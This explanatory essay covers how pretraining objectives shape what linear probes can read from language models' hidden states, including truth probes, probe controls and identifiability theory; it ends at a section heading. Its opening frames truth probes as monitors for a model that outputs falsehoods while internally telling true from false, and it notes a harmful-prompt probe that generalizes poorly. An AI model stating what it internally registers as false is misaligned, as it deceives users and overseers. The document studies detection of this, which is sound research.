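# How pretraining objectives affect what linear probes can read from a model

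## Pretraining objectives, layers and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to predict a property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. Training the probe doesn't change the network's weights. Truth probes interest AI safety researchers because a language model can output a falsehood while its internal states still separate true statements from false ones. A detector that uses those states and takes little compute would help people supervise the model.

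Most work on truth probes uses models trained to predict the next word. Other models are trained on different tasks, such as filling in blanks or removing noise, and some of these now write text too. Should a truth probe that works on one model also work on a model trained in another way?

A probe fitted to one model cannot be applied to another if their internal vectors differ in length. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason for the coordinates of two separately trained networks to correspond. Researchers can instead fit a new probe to the second model using the same statements. Whether they should expect a similar score depends on how the training task shaped the model's internal states and which of those states the probe reads.

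### Four training tasks

Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of training. It uses large amounts of unlabelled data and comes before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The pretraining objective is the task the model is trained on in this phase, expressed as a loss, which is a number that training reduces. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "Rome is in Italy" has four tokens if each word counts as one. The examples below show how four common objectives use this sentence, with □ for a hidden token.

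| Objective | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "Rome", then "Rome is", then "Rome is in" | "is", then "in", then "Italy" |
| Masked | "□ is in Italy" | "Rome" |
| Contrastive | "Rome is in Italy", a paraphrase ("Rome lies in Italy") and an unrelated sentence ("The soup is cold") | Similar vectors for the first two sentences, a different one for the third |
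| Denoising | Copies with varying damage, such as "Rome □ in Italy" or "□ □ in □" | The original sentence |

Most chat models are pretrained with the causal objective, also called autoregressive. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write its loss as −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t in the sequence. Their masked loss is −Σ log p(xᵢ | the masked sentence), summed over the masked positions only. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, choose those positions with the classic method from BERT, Google's 2018 text model. They select 15% of the tokens for prediction, replace 80% of these with a placeholder and 10% with a random token, and leave the rest unchanged.

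Denoising in text looks much like masked prediction. The training procedure in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), a diffusion language model, draws a noise level t between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. The loss is the masked loss multiplied by 1/t, averaged over noise levels, so that copies with few masked tokens still count. To generate text, the model starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several steps. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes this objective as very similar to BERT's. The main difference is that diffusion training varies the share of masked tokens from almost none to all, while BERT keeps it fixed. In images, the corruption is usually added random noise instead of masking, so the two objectives differ more.

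Contrastive training compares whole items, such as sentences. *BidirLM* (2026) uses the InfoNCE loss, usually written −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]. Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between a sentence's vector and its partner's, and the sⱼ are the sentence's similarities to its partner and to unrelated sentences. The constant τ sets how heavily the loss penalizes unrelated sentences whose vectors are close to the original sentence's. This loss does not require the model to recover any particular word.

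### Hidden states and the direction of attention

Nearly all the language models in this literature are Transformers, which are stacks of layers that each update one vector per token. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons usually use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total.

Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens' states, and an attention mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the main designs. In an encoder such as BERT, each token can attend to tokens on both sides of it, while in a causal decoder such as GPT, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

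This matters for truth probes. In a causal decoder, the hidden states for "Rome", "is" and "in" are identical at every layer for "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is in Spain", because later words cannot affect them. A probe at any of those positions therefore can't distinguish the true sentence from the false one, and has to be applied at the last word or later. In an encoder, even the state for "Rome" can differ between the two sentences from the first layer on.

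Attention direction usually changes along with the objective. A model trained to predict the next word would copy the answer if it could attend to the right, whereas a model trained to fill in blanks benefits from context on both sides. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, switch the same network from masked to causal training and back, changing only the attention mask and the loss. Even then, two things change, so a difference between a masked encoder and a causal decoder could come from either the mask or the loss.

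The pairing of training objective and attention pattern is a convention that designers can break. Wang and colleagues trained causal decoders with a masked objective, among other combinations. *WeDLM* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion language model under strictly causal attention. It moves the visible tokens to the front of the sequence and puts the masked tokens behind them, while keeping each token's original position number. Every masked token can then attend to all the visible text without attending forwards in the reordered sequence.

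### Fitting and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked out the linear probing procedure on image classifiers, and it applies to text almost unchanged. The researcher runs the network on labelled examples, with its weights frozen throughout, and records the hidden state h at one layer for each example. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. The fit usually minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. This problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima. The probe is judged by its performance on new examples.

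A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.5 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still need recalibrating before it can trigger alarms correctly.

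Researchers must also choose which layer and token position to probe, and how to pool many token states into one vector. *BidirLM* allows either the last token's state or the average over all tokens. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) uses a special summary token for bidirectional models and the average over tokens for causal models, which have no such token. Each choice is sensible for its own kind of model, but a gap between the two groups could then reflect how the states were read as much as how the models were trained. Averaging over tokens in every model doesn't fully solve this, because a decoder's average for "Rome is in Spain" includes three states computed before the model reads "Spain", the word that makes the sentence false.

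### Present is not the same as linearly readable

A linear probe can fail to read a property that the hidden state fully determines. Suppose a state's two coordinates are independent random bits, a and b, and the property is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The state determines the property, but a linear classifier cannot compute it because no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1).

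A linear probe can get the XOR of two bits, a and b, right on three of the four inputs. For example, the rule "a + b is more than ½" errs only on (1,1). To get all four right, the score w₁a + w₂b + c would have to be positive at (0,1) and (1,0) and negative at (0,0) and (1,1). But the two scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which cannot be both positive and negative, so accuracy over the four inputs is at most 75%.

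If the product ab is added as a third coordinate, a linear classifier reaches 100% accuracy, because the exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab. The product adds no new information, since it can be computed from a and b, but it puts the existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turn this distinction into a measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They choose a family of predictors and measure how much the best achievable log loss falls when those predictors can use the data. If the family includes every function, this reduction equals Shannon's mutual information. If it includes only linear (logistic) classifiers, the bits a and b provide no usable information about their exclusive-or, although they provide one full bit of Shannon information. Adding their product as an input raises the usable information to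 one bit. Without the product, an ordinary probe fitted by cross-entropy would end up with zero weights and could only guess, so its accuracy would be well below the 75% ceiling. Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example: a ciphertext is as informative as its plaintext only to a reader with unlimited computing power.

Each layer computes its states only from the previous layer's states, so by the data processing inequality, the states of a later layer, taken together, cannot contain more information about the input than those of an earlier one. A linear probe can still read more from the later layer, because the inequality does not limit how readable the information is. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that a probe for the image's class made errors on 94% of images after the first block of layers and on 31% after the last.

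A single token's state can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention can bring it in from other tokens. The state for "Italy" starts with only that word and its position, but a layer later it may also reflect "Rome". Voita and colleagues found that, in a masked language model, a token's state lost information about the token's own identity through the lower layers and regained it in the top two. This was possible only because the surrounding tokens' states had kept enough information to rebuild it.

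When a linear probe at one token improves with depth, either attention has brought information to that token or the layers have made information already there easier to read linearly. The pretraining objective can affect both, and researchers have formal results on what some objectives make linear in the final layer.

### What to compare a score with

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. One way to judge is to compare it with the score from a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. Probes on such networks do surprisingly well. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. But how well these probes do depends on the property being probed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*,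 probed a small language model for whether a sentence contained a morally loaded word. Mean accuracy rose from 0.586 before training to 0.942 after 4,000 steps.

Another worry is that the probe learns the task instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise the label for each word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers, a linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This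 is a strong argument for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe's 71.2% on random labels shows that it can also memorise a lot.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. An untrained version of the network reached 96.3% accuracy, close to the trained second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and the untrained network, and that probes on them rely on it. Accuracy comparisons between objectives could mislead for the same reason, since one objective may make word identity easier to recover than another does.

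Assigning a random label to each word makes little sense as a control when the property belongs to a whole sentence, as truth does, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend the method. One alternative is to shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, to check whether its probes were only detecting how far along a chain of reasoning each state came from. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by a mean of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For a truth dataset, labels could be shuffled within each topic or sentence template.

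Training a classifier on the raw input checks whether the network is needed. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, a classifier using only word counts scored 0.86 on the sentences with a morally loaded word, and 0.63 on harder pairs in which mild words changed the moral sense of the same action. The more informative test on the harder pairs used a kind of sentence absent from the probe's training data, where the probe scored 0.848 and the word-count classifier 0.598. Without such a test, results can greatly overstate how well a probe generalizes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe for malicious prompts on Gemma-3-4b scored 99.6% on data like its training set and 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests.

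Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy inflates the result. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the probe at each layer guesses between two labels, and the test set has 200 examples. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would show about 57% accuracy by luck. Layers of one model are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, and the effect is larger in deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. Choosing the layer on separate validation data before looking at the test set avoids this problem. Claims about which layer is best need even more care, because Reblitz-Richardson found that the best layer changed with the probe's random seed.

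### Two readable properties in eight models

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, August 2026) shows how much these comparisons can change a conclusion. The researchers gave eight language models technical drawings written as text, with shapes and coordinates but no stated constraints, and probed for two properties. The local property was which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two shapes. The global property was whether the whole drawing had too few constraints, too many or the right number. They averaged token states within each shape's description and tried eight relative depths per model. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

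| Input to the classifier | Local relation | Global status |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Raw numbers, linear classifier | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Raw numbers, boosted decision trees | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Untrained network, linear probe | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Pretrained network, linear probe | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |
| Gain from pretraining | 0.174–0.220 | 0.041–0.051 |

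Pretraining adds very little to the probes' score on the global property, most of which is available from random weights. The pretrained probes alone would not reveal this, since their scores make the global property look at least as well represented as the local one. Boosted trees, which can combine inputs non-linearly, recover both properties from the raw numbers about as well as the pretrained probes do, so the information was already in the text. A linear classifier on the same numbers barely beats chance on the global property. Random layers apparently mix the numbers in enough non-linear ways to make up the difference, much as the product ab did for the exclusive-or.

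Shuffled-label controls would not have revealed this. The local probes beat theirs by 0.558 to 0.597, but the control tests whether a probe can fit noise, and a probe on an untrained network can also pass it.

Liang and colleagues used only one data split and one random initialisation per architecture. They also read every score at the layer where the pretrained model did best on the local property, which slightly favours finding a local gain, and their error bars leave out the uncertainty from that choice. Neither limitation is likely to explain a gap between roughly 0.2 and 0.05 that appears in all eight models. In the three models they tested on a second set of drawings, the local gain was 0.118 to 0.160. All eight models were pretrained to predict the next word, so the study measures the effect of pretraining but doesn't compare objectives.

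Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a high probe score leaves open whether the model uses the property. When Liang and colleagues asked the models to name the local relation, macro-F1 ranged from 0.028 to 0.344, compared with 0.683 to 0.725 for probes on the same examples. They also shifted the hidden states of three of the models along the average difference between two classes. This produced the intended answer at most 7% of the time, no more reliably than shifts in random directions. Fine-tuning those three models on 400 labelled pairs raised the macro-F1 of their own answers to between 0.637 and 0.699.

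## Theory: what each objective makes linear in the final layer

The output layer of most networks takes weighted sums of the final hidden state, as a linear probe does, and training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network. If the loss can reach its minimum only when the weighted sums take certain values, a probe can read those values from the same state. Working out the minimum of each loss therefore shows some of what must be linearly readable in the final layer, though the state may hold other properties in linear form too.

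### Causal and masked prediction

A language model has an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. Given a final hidden state h, computed from the text x, the model assigns token y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(h · g(y)) / Σ exp(h · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This function is the softmax. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form. For two candidate tokens a and b, the sum cancels:

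log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = h · (g(a) − g(b)).

The log-odds of token a against token b equal the output of a linear probe on the final layer, whose weights are the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training text, so in a perfectly trained model a linear probe can read the true log-odds of any two tokens.

Suppose "are" and "is" are equally likely after "The sheep", but "are" is nine times as likely as "is" after "The sheep in the fields". The log-odds of "are" over "is" then rise from log 1 = 0 to log 9 ≈ 2.2, so the score h · (g(are) − g(is)) must also rise by 2.2, regardless of how the network computes that "sheep" is plural.

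This shift is harder for a probe to use when other things also move the same odds. If the score is normally distributed within singular and plural contexts with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 2.2 between the means gives an AUROC of 0.94. With a standard deviation of 4, the AUROC falls to 0.65. A probe can do better by combining several token pairs that depend on number, such as "have" and "has". But if a property raises the odds in some contexts and lowers them in others, like the exclusive-or in the previous section, the equation doesn't guarantee that any single direction will reveal it. A property that never affects the next token may be absent from the final state.

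The same equation holds for masked prediction, except that x includes text on both sides of the blank. By Bayes' rule, the two sets of log-odds differ by one term:

log [p(a | left, right) / p(b | left, right)] = log [p(a | left) / p(b | left)] + log [p(right | left, a) / p(right | left, b)].

If the words "eating its hay" in "The sheep □ eating its hay" are nine times as likely after "is" as after "are", they must shift the masked model's state at the blank towards "is" by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in log-odds. A causal model's state at "sheep" cannot reflect this evidence, because those words come later.

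These requirements apply only where the loss scores a prediction. A causal model's loss covers nearly every position, but BERT's covers only a small share of tokens, most of them hidden, while a probe on an ordinary sentence reads the states at visible tokens. Of the few scored tokens that BERT's training doesn't hide, half are left unchanged and half are replaced with random tokens. At these positions, the optimal log-odds of the visible token v against another token b are the log-odds from the surrounding words plus log(V + 1), where V is the vocabulary size. For 30,000 tokens, the extra term is about 10.3. The state must still reflect how well v fits its context, but the prediction depends mostly on v's identity. This fits Voita and colleagues' finding that a masked model's states regain token identity in the top layers.

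Diffusion language models usually compute the loss only at masked positions. The final layer's state at a visible token is then not used for any prediction, so the loss doesn't directly constrain it. A weak probe score at a visible token could therefore be due more to the choice of position than to the objective.

### Models with the same output probabilities

Roeder and colleagues prove that the same properties are linearly readable from the final layers of two separately trained models if two conditions hold. The models must give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their output vectors must be diverse. This means that, for states with M coordinates, there are M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models.

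The proof stacks M copies of the log-odds equation. If the columns of L and L′ are the two models' difference vectors, equal log-odds give L′ᵀh′ = Lᵀh. Both matrices are invertible, so h′ = Ah for a fixed invertible matrix A. Language models easily satisfy the diversity condition. For example, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than its state has coordinates.

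A probe with weights w on the second model computes w · h′ = (Aᵀw) · h, so a probe with weights Aᵀw gives the same scores on the first model. The best linear probe is therefore equally accurate on both. Researchers often penalize large weights, though, and the fitted probes can then differ because A may shrink some directions and stretch others.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They fitted the best linear maps between the states of each pair of models and found much higher correlations at the last layer than at three earlier ones. The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, but it doesn't strictly apply here because the four models have states of different dimensions and don't predict identical probabilities.

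*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement that the two states have the same number of dimensions. Without diversity, some directions of the state may have no effect on any output probability. The theorem then guarantees a linear match only between the parts of the two states that do affect the output, because training could distort the other parts arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

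They then ask which linear properties all such equivalent models share. Their definition of linear probing uses a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model passes if a linear classifier on its state after s alone gives the same yes/no probabilities as the model gives after reading s and then q. This happens, for example, if the state after s and q is a linear function of the state after s, plus a constant, in the directions that decide between "yes" and "no". If this linear relation involves only the parts of the states that affect predictions, it holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

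This theorem doesn't establish that any particular property is linear. It also concerns the model's own answers, so the classifier it guarantees would reproduce the model's factual mistakes. Marconato and colleagues add that real models may lack the capacity to match their training distribution exactly, and that a softmax gives some probability even to texts that never occur. Their result also assumes a shared vocabulary, which models from different developers often don't have.

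### Contrastive training

The InfoNCE loss treats contrastive training as a multiple-choice problem. Given an input x, the network must pick out its partner from a set of candidates. The partner comes from the distribution p(x̃ | x), and the other candidates come from the overall distribution p(x̃). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate is the partner is proportional to p(x̃ | x)/p(x̃). The loss applies a softmax to the similarities s divided by τ, so it reaches its minimum when

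s(x, x̃)/τ = log [p(x̃ | x) / p(x̃)] + c(x).

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the two views, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The term c(x) is the same for every candidate and cancels in the softmax.

Suppose a property has two equally common values, and the two views of an item agree on it 90% of the time. Agreement contributes log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 to the optimal score and disagreement contributes log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61, a gap of 2.2. If two candidates differ only in this property, the difference between their vectors, divided by τ, gives the weights of a linear probe that scores inputs +2.2 if they have one value and −2.2 if they have the other. This scaled difference plays the same role as g(a) − g(b) in a language model.

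If the views agree only half the time, as they would by chance, both contributions are log 1 = 0. For example, when the training procedure gives each view of a photograph its own random tint, the probability of the tint appears in both p(x̃ | x) and p(x̃) and cancels. The network can therefore drop the tint without increasing its loss. At the exact optimum, it must drop the tint if the candidates' vectors vary in every direction, because two inputs with the same scores against all candidates must then have the same vector.

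The information a contrastive model keeps therefore depends on how researchers choose the pairs. Paraphrases share their meaning, so training a sentence model on them favors different vectors for "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is in Spain". If the pairs only share a topic, these two sentences could be paired, and training would push their vectors together.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove a stronger result about latent variables, the hidden quantities that generate an input, such as an object's position and the lighting. They assume that each input's latent variables form a point on a sphere, that these points are spread uniformly, that the partner's point tends to lie near the input's own with no preferred direction, and that different points produce different inputs. With unlimited unrelated examples, a sufficiently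 flexible network that minimizes the loss recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. A linear probe can then read any weighted sum of them, and any property that depends on whether such a sum exceeds a threshold.

In their experiments, the relation stayed close to linear even when the assumed distribution was badly wrong. But Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that such theories don't match how people train contrastive models. The theories assume either that all latent variables change equally between views or that some stay fixed, but heavy cropping changes them all by different amounts. The paper's modified loss allows for this and recovered more of the lost information on two image datasets, although accuracy on downstream tasks fell. This suggests that keeping more latent variables doesn't always help with the property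 a researcher cares about.

### Predicting vectors instead of inputs

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also learn from related views, but they predict one view's vector from the other's and need no unrelated examples. The network could predict perfectly by giving every input the same vector. LeJEPA, a recent version, prevents this by requiring the vectors to follow a standard normal distribution.

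*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that this combination recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection if they are independent and normally distributed, and if each has the same correlation ρ between the two views. Any function of the latent variables splits into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, whose correlations between views are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on (0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for ρ = 0.9). Any non-linear part therefore makes the two vectors agree less, so only a linear function minimizes the loss. The result also holds approximately when training is imperfect, with an error that shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum.

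In worlds where each latent variable changes independently through added random noise, this guarantee holds only for the normal distribution. It does not cover a latent variable that takes just two values, such as true and false. A linear probe can still read a property that depends on whether a normally distributed latent variable exceeds a threshold. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to directions and rotations, and warns that a target distribution of the wrong shape can distort the learned space.

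Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless for linear probes. According to *Social-JEPA* (2026), a prediction error of zero stays zero under any invertible linear change of the vectors, so two models with zero error can differ by such a change. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each latent variable separately, which the LeJEPA theorem does not guarantee. Separate recovery matters for interpreting single coordinates, but a linear probe doesn't need it because it can undo a rotation.

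### Denoising with squared error

Image denoisers usually minimize the squared distance between their output d and the clean image x. For a given noisy image x̃, the expected loss is

E[‖x − d‖² | x̃] = ‖d − E[x | x̃]‖² + a term that does not depend on d.

The minimum is at d = E[x | x̃], the average of all clean images that could have produced x̃, weighted by their probability. If a pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1), the best output is grey (0.5). When the output layer is linear, a linear probe on the state before it can read every pixel of this average image. With very little noise, the average is almost identical to the input, so this guarantees little more than a probe could read from the raw pixels.

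Squared error also favours whatever accounts for most of the variance. Suppose images differ in overall brightness, with a variance of 100, and independently in shape, with a variance of 1. A state that can hold two numbers can store both, but if it can hold only one, storing brightness leaves an error of 1 and storing shape leaves an error of 100. The network should therefore keep brightness, even if a later task depends only on shape.

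*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) shows that a linear network trained to reconstruct its input keeps the directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis does. Classifiers trained on images from TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, reached 45% accuracy when the images were filtered to keep the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance. They reached 55% with low-variance directions that explain only about 20%. The classifiers were non-linear networks, so the test shows where useful information lies in the pixels but doesn't measure what a linear probe would read from a trained model.

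In another experiment, which bears directly on probes, pairs of networks learned to reconstruct images, and one network in each pair was also trained with a classification loss. Accuracy on ten ImageNet classes could range from 50% to almost 90% even when reconstruction errors were nearly identical. The reconstruction loss evidently leaves a lot undetermined about how readable a class is.

Adding noise to the input doesn't necessarily help. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, keeping a direction of variance v reduces the error by v²/(v + σ²), which increases with v, so the network keeps the same directions as before. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in their linear setting, this kind of noise has no effect on later classification. Masking can help because the network must fill in each hidden patch from the rest of the image. In their calculations, masking improved the features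 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but most forms of it made them worse for handwritten Arabic digits. This variance argument doesn't carry over directly to text diffusion, which uses a softmax over tokens.

### Reconstruction against matching

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with joint embedding, the family that includes contrastive training and JEPAs, by solving both problems exactly for linear networks. Reconstruction ranks features by how much variance the network can restore from an altered input, while joint embedding ranks them by the share of their variance that two altered copies of an input have in common.

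In the brightness example, suppose the training procedure also changes each copy's brightness at random, with a variance of 100α². Shape stays fixed, so its shared fraction is 1, while that of brightness is 1/(1 + α²). Joint embedding therefore favors shape for any α above zero. For reconstruction, the relevant values are 1 for shape and 100/(1 + α²) for brightness, so it favors shape only if α² exceeds 99.

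The ranking can reverse when the irrelevant feature is weak. Suppose brightness has a variance of 0.25 and the procedure disturbs shape with a variance of 1. Reconstruction now scores shape at 0.5 and brightness at 0.25 or less, so it keeps shape even if the procedure doesn't change brightness. Joint embedding gives shape a shared fraction of 0.5, so it ranks brightness lower only when α² is above 1.

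More data can make up for badly chosen alterations in supervised learning, but not in either of these methods. The formulas hold for linear networks, but deep image networks show a similar pattern when the images are corrupted. The theory implies that which family is better for a probe depends on how strong the property is in the input and on what the training procedure changes.

### What the theorems leave open

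Most of these results concern the vector on which the loss acts, but probes often read vectors from earlier in the network. BERT has a small non-linear layer between its last Transformer layer and its output vectors, and researchers usually discard the last layers of contrastive image networks after training. Truth probes often use middle layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to these earlier vectors, including those of masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden image patches.

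If two training runs have final outputs that agree, and their later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then their middle states match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The square root is 0 if the later layers preserve distances exactly, but rises to 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 1.73 for L = 1. L is hard to measure in a real network. Even a perfect match would show only that the runs agree, and a linear probe could still fail to read a property from either one.

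Imperfect training weakens the final-layer results too. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, yet no linear map relates their states. This is possible because the loss depends very little on tokens that are almost impossible. Lowering a wrong token's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ changes the loss on the right token by about 10⁻⁵, but it changes the wrong token's log-odds by 6.9, and the state has to produce those log-odds. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar states in real image classifiers with similar accuracy, apparently for a related reason. The final-layer results should be more reliable for a property that affects the odds of common tokens than for one that affects only rare ones.

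Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between models, based on how their log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close by this measure have similar states. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

The theorems of Roeder and Marconato assume that two models give equal output probabilities for the same inputs, which is the largest gap for comparing objectives. Causal and masked models predict from different context, so their distributions would differ even after perfect training. Two causal models trained on different text also fail this condition. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds of the same order for both objectives when a model learns from examples in its prompt, but similar errors don't imply similar hidden states. None of these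 theorems limits how much a probe's score can change between objectives.

| Objective | Guaranteed linear content at the optimum | Missing guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Log-odds of the next token, given the text to the left | Properties that don't move these odds, or move them in opposite directions in different contexts |
| Masked, including text diffusion | Log-odds of a hidden token, given the text on both sides | The same properties, and the final states of visible tokens if the loss covers only masked ones |
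| Contrastive | Pointwise mutual information with any fixed candidate, up to a constant for each input; latent variables up to rotation and scale under strong assumptions | Properties that vary independently between the two views |
| Latent prediction (LeJEPA) | Independent, normally distributed latent variables, up to rotation or reflection | Latent variables with other distributions, including two-valued ones |
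| Squared-error denoising | The average clean input, given the noisy one | Low-variance properties when the state has limited room, and properties that are not linear in the average input |

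## Theory: how predicting text can make truth linearly readable

The log-odds results cover properties that affect the next token. Once a causal model has read a statement, knowing whether it is true reduces the model's loss only if that helps predict later text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it does help, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely after a claim that the Moon landing was a hoax.

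### Evidence that falsehoods cluster

The idea grew out of a proposal by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, that language models learn to recognise truthful kinds of author. They trained small causal models on equations by four simulated authors. In one setup, two authors were mostly truthful about every operator and the other two were mostly untruthful. In another, each author was truthful about different operators. Linear probes could more easily predict whether a model's answer would be true in the first setup. Every equation was tagged with its author, whereas Ravfogel's data have no such cues, so a model can detect a falsehood only by comparing it with a fact it has memorised.

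Ravfogel and colleagues checked the hypothesis on real text, using Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. The annotators were certain about 71,274 events and marked 2.09% of those as not having happened. If the events that had not happened were scattered at random across articles, the probability that neither of two events from the same article had happened would be 0.0209² ≈ 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

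This is weak evidence about falsehood because the check counts events described as not happening, rather than false statements. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who built the *MAVEN-FACT* dataset, asked annotators to judge events from the text alone. In "the driver was unable to stop in time", the stop certainly did not happen, but the sentence may well be true. Annotators also followed a rule that if an event had certainly not happened, its preconditions got the same label. That rule would produce some clustering by itself.

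### What a model gains by inferring truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built artificial data in which the hypothesis holds perfectly. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". The subjects x and x′ are random, and each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A hidden truth bit T determines how the attributes y and y′ are chosen. With probability ρ, both are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from all A attributes.

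Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes and must predict y′. If it has also inferred T, its loss is 0 on true examples and log A on false ones, where every attribute is equally likely. If it ignores T, the best it can do is give g(x′) a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly. Its loss is then about −log ρ on true examples and log A − log(1 − ρ) on false ones. Inferring T therefore saves −log ρ on a fraction ρ of the examples and −log(1 − ρ) on the rest. For large A, the average saving is

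H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.5, this is 1 bit per example. For ρ = 0.99, it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits, and over four-fifths of that comes from the 1% of examples that are false. The model can achieve nearly all of this reduction, because the first pair reveals T unless a random attribute matches the correct one, which has probability only 1/A.

In real text, one statement's truth probably carries much less information about another's. If truth values clustered only as strongly as the labels in the Wikipedia check, it would carry about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for perfect clustering with the same share of falsehoods. Long documents give a model many statements to learn from, and misinformation may cluster more than denied events do, but the Wikipedia check doesn't measure either effect.

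### How one layer makes truth linear

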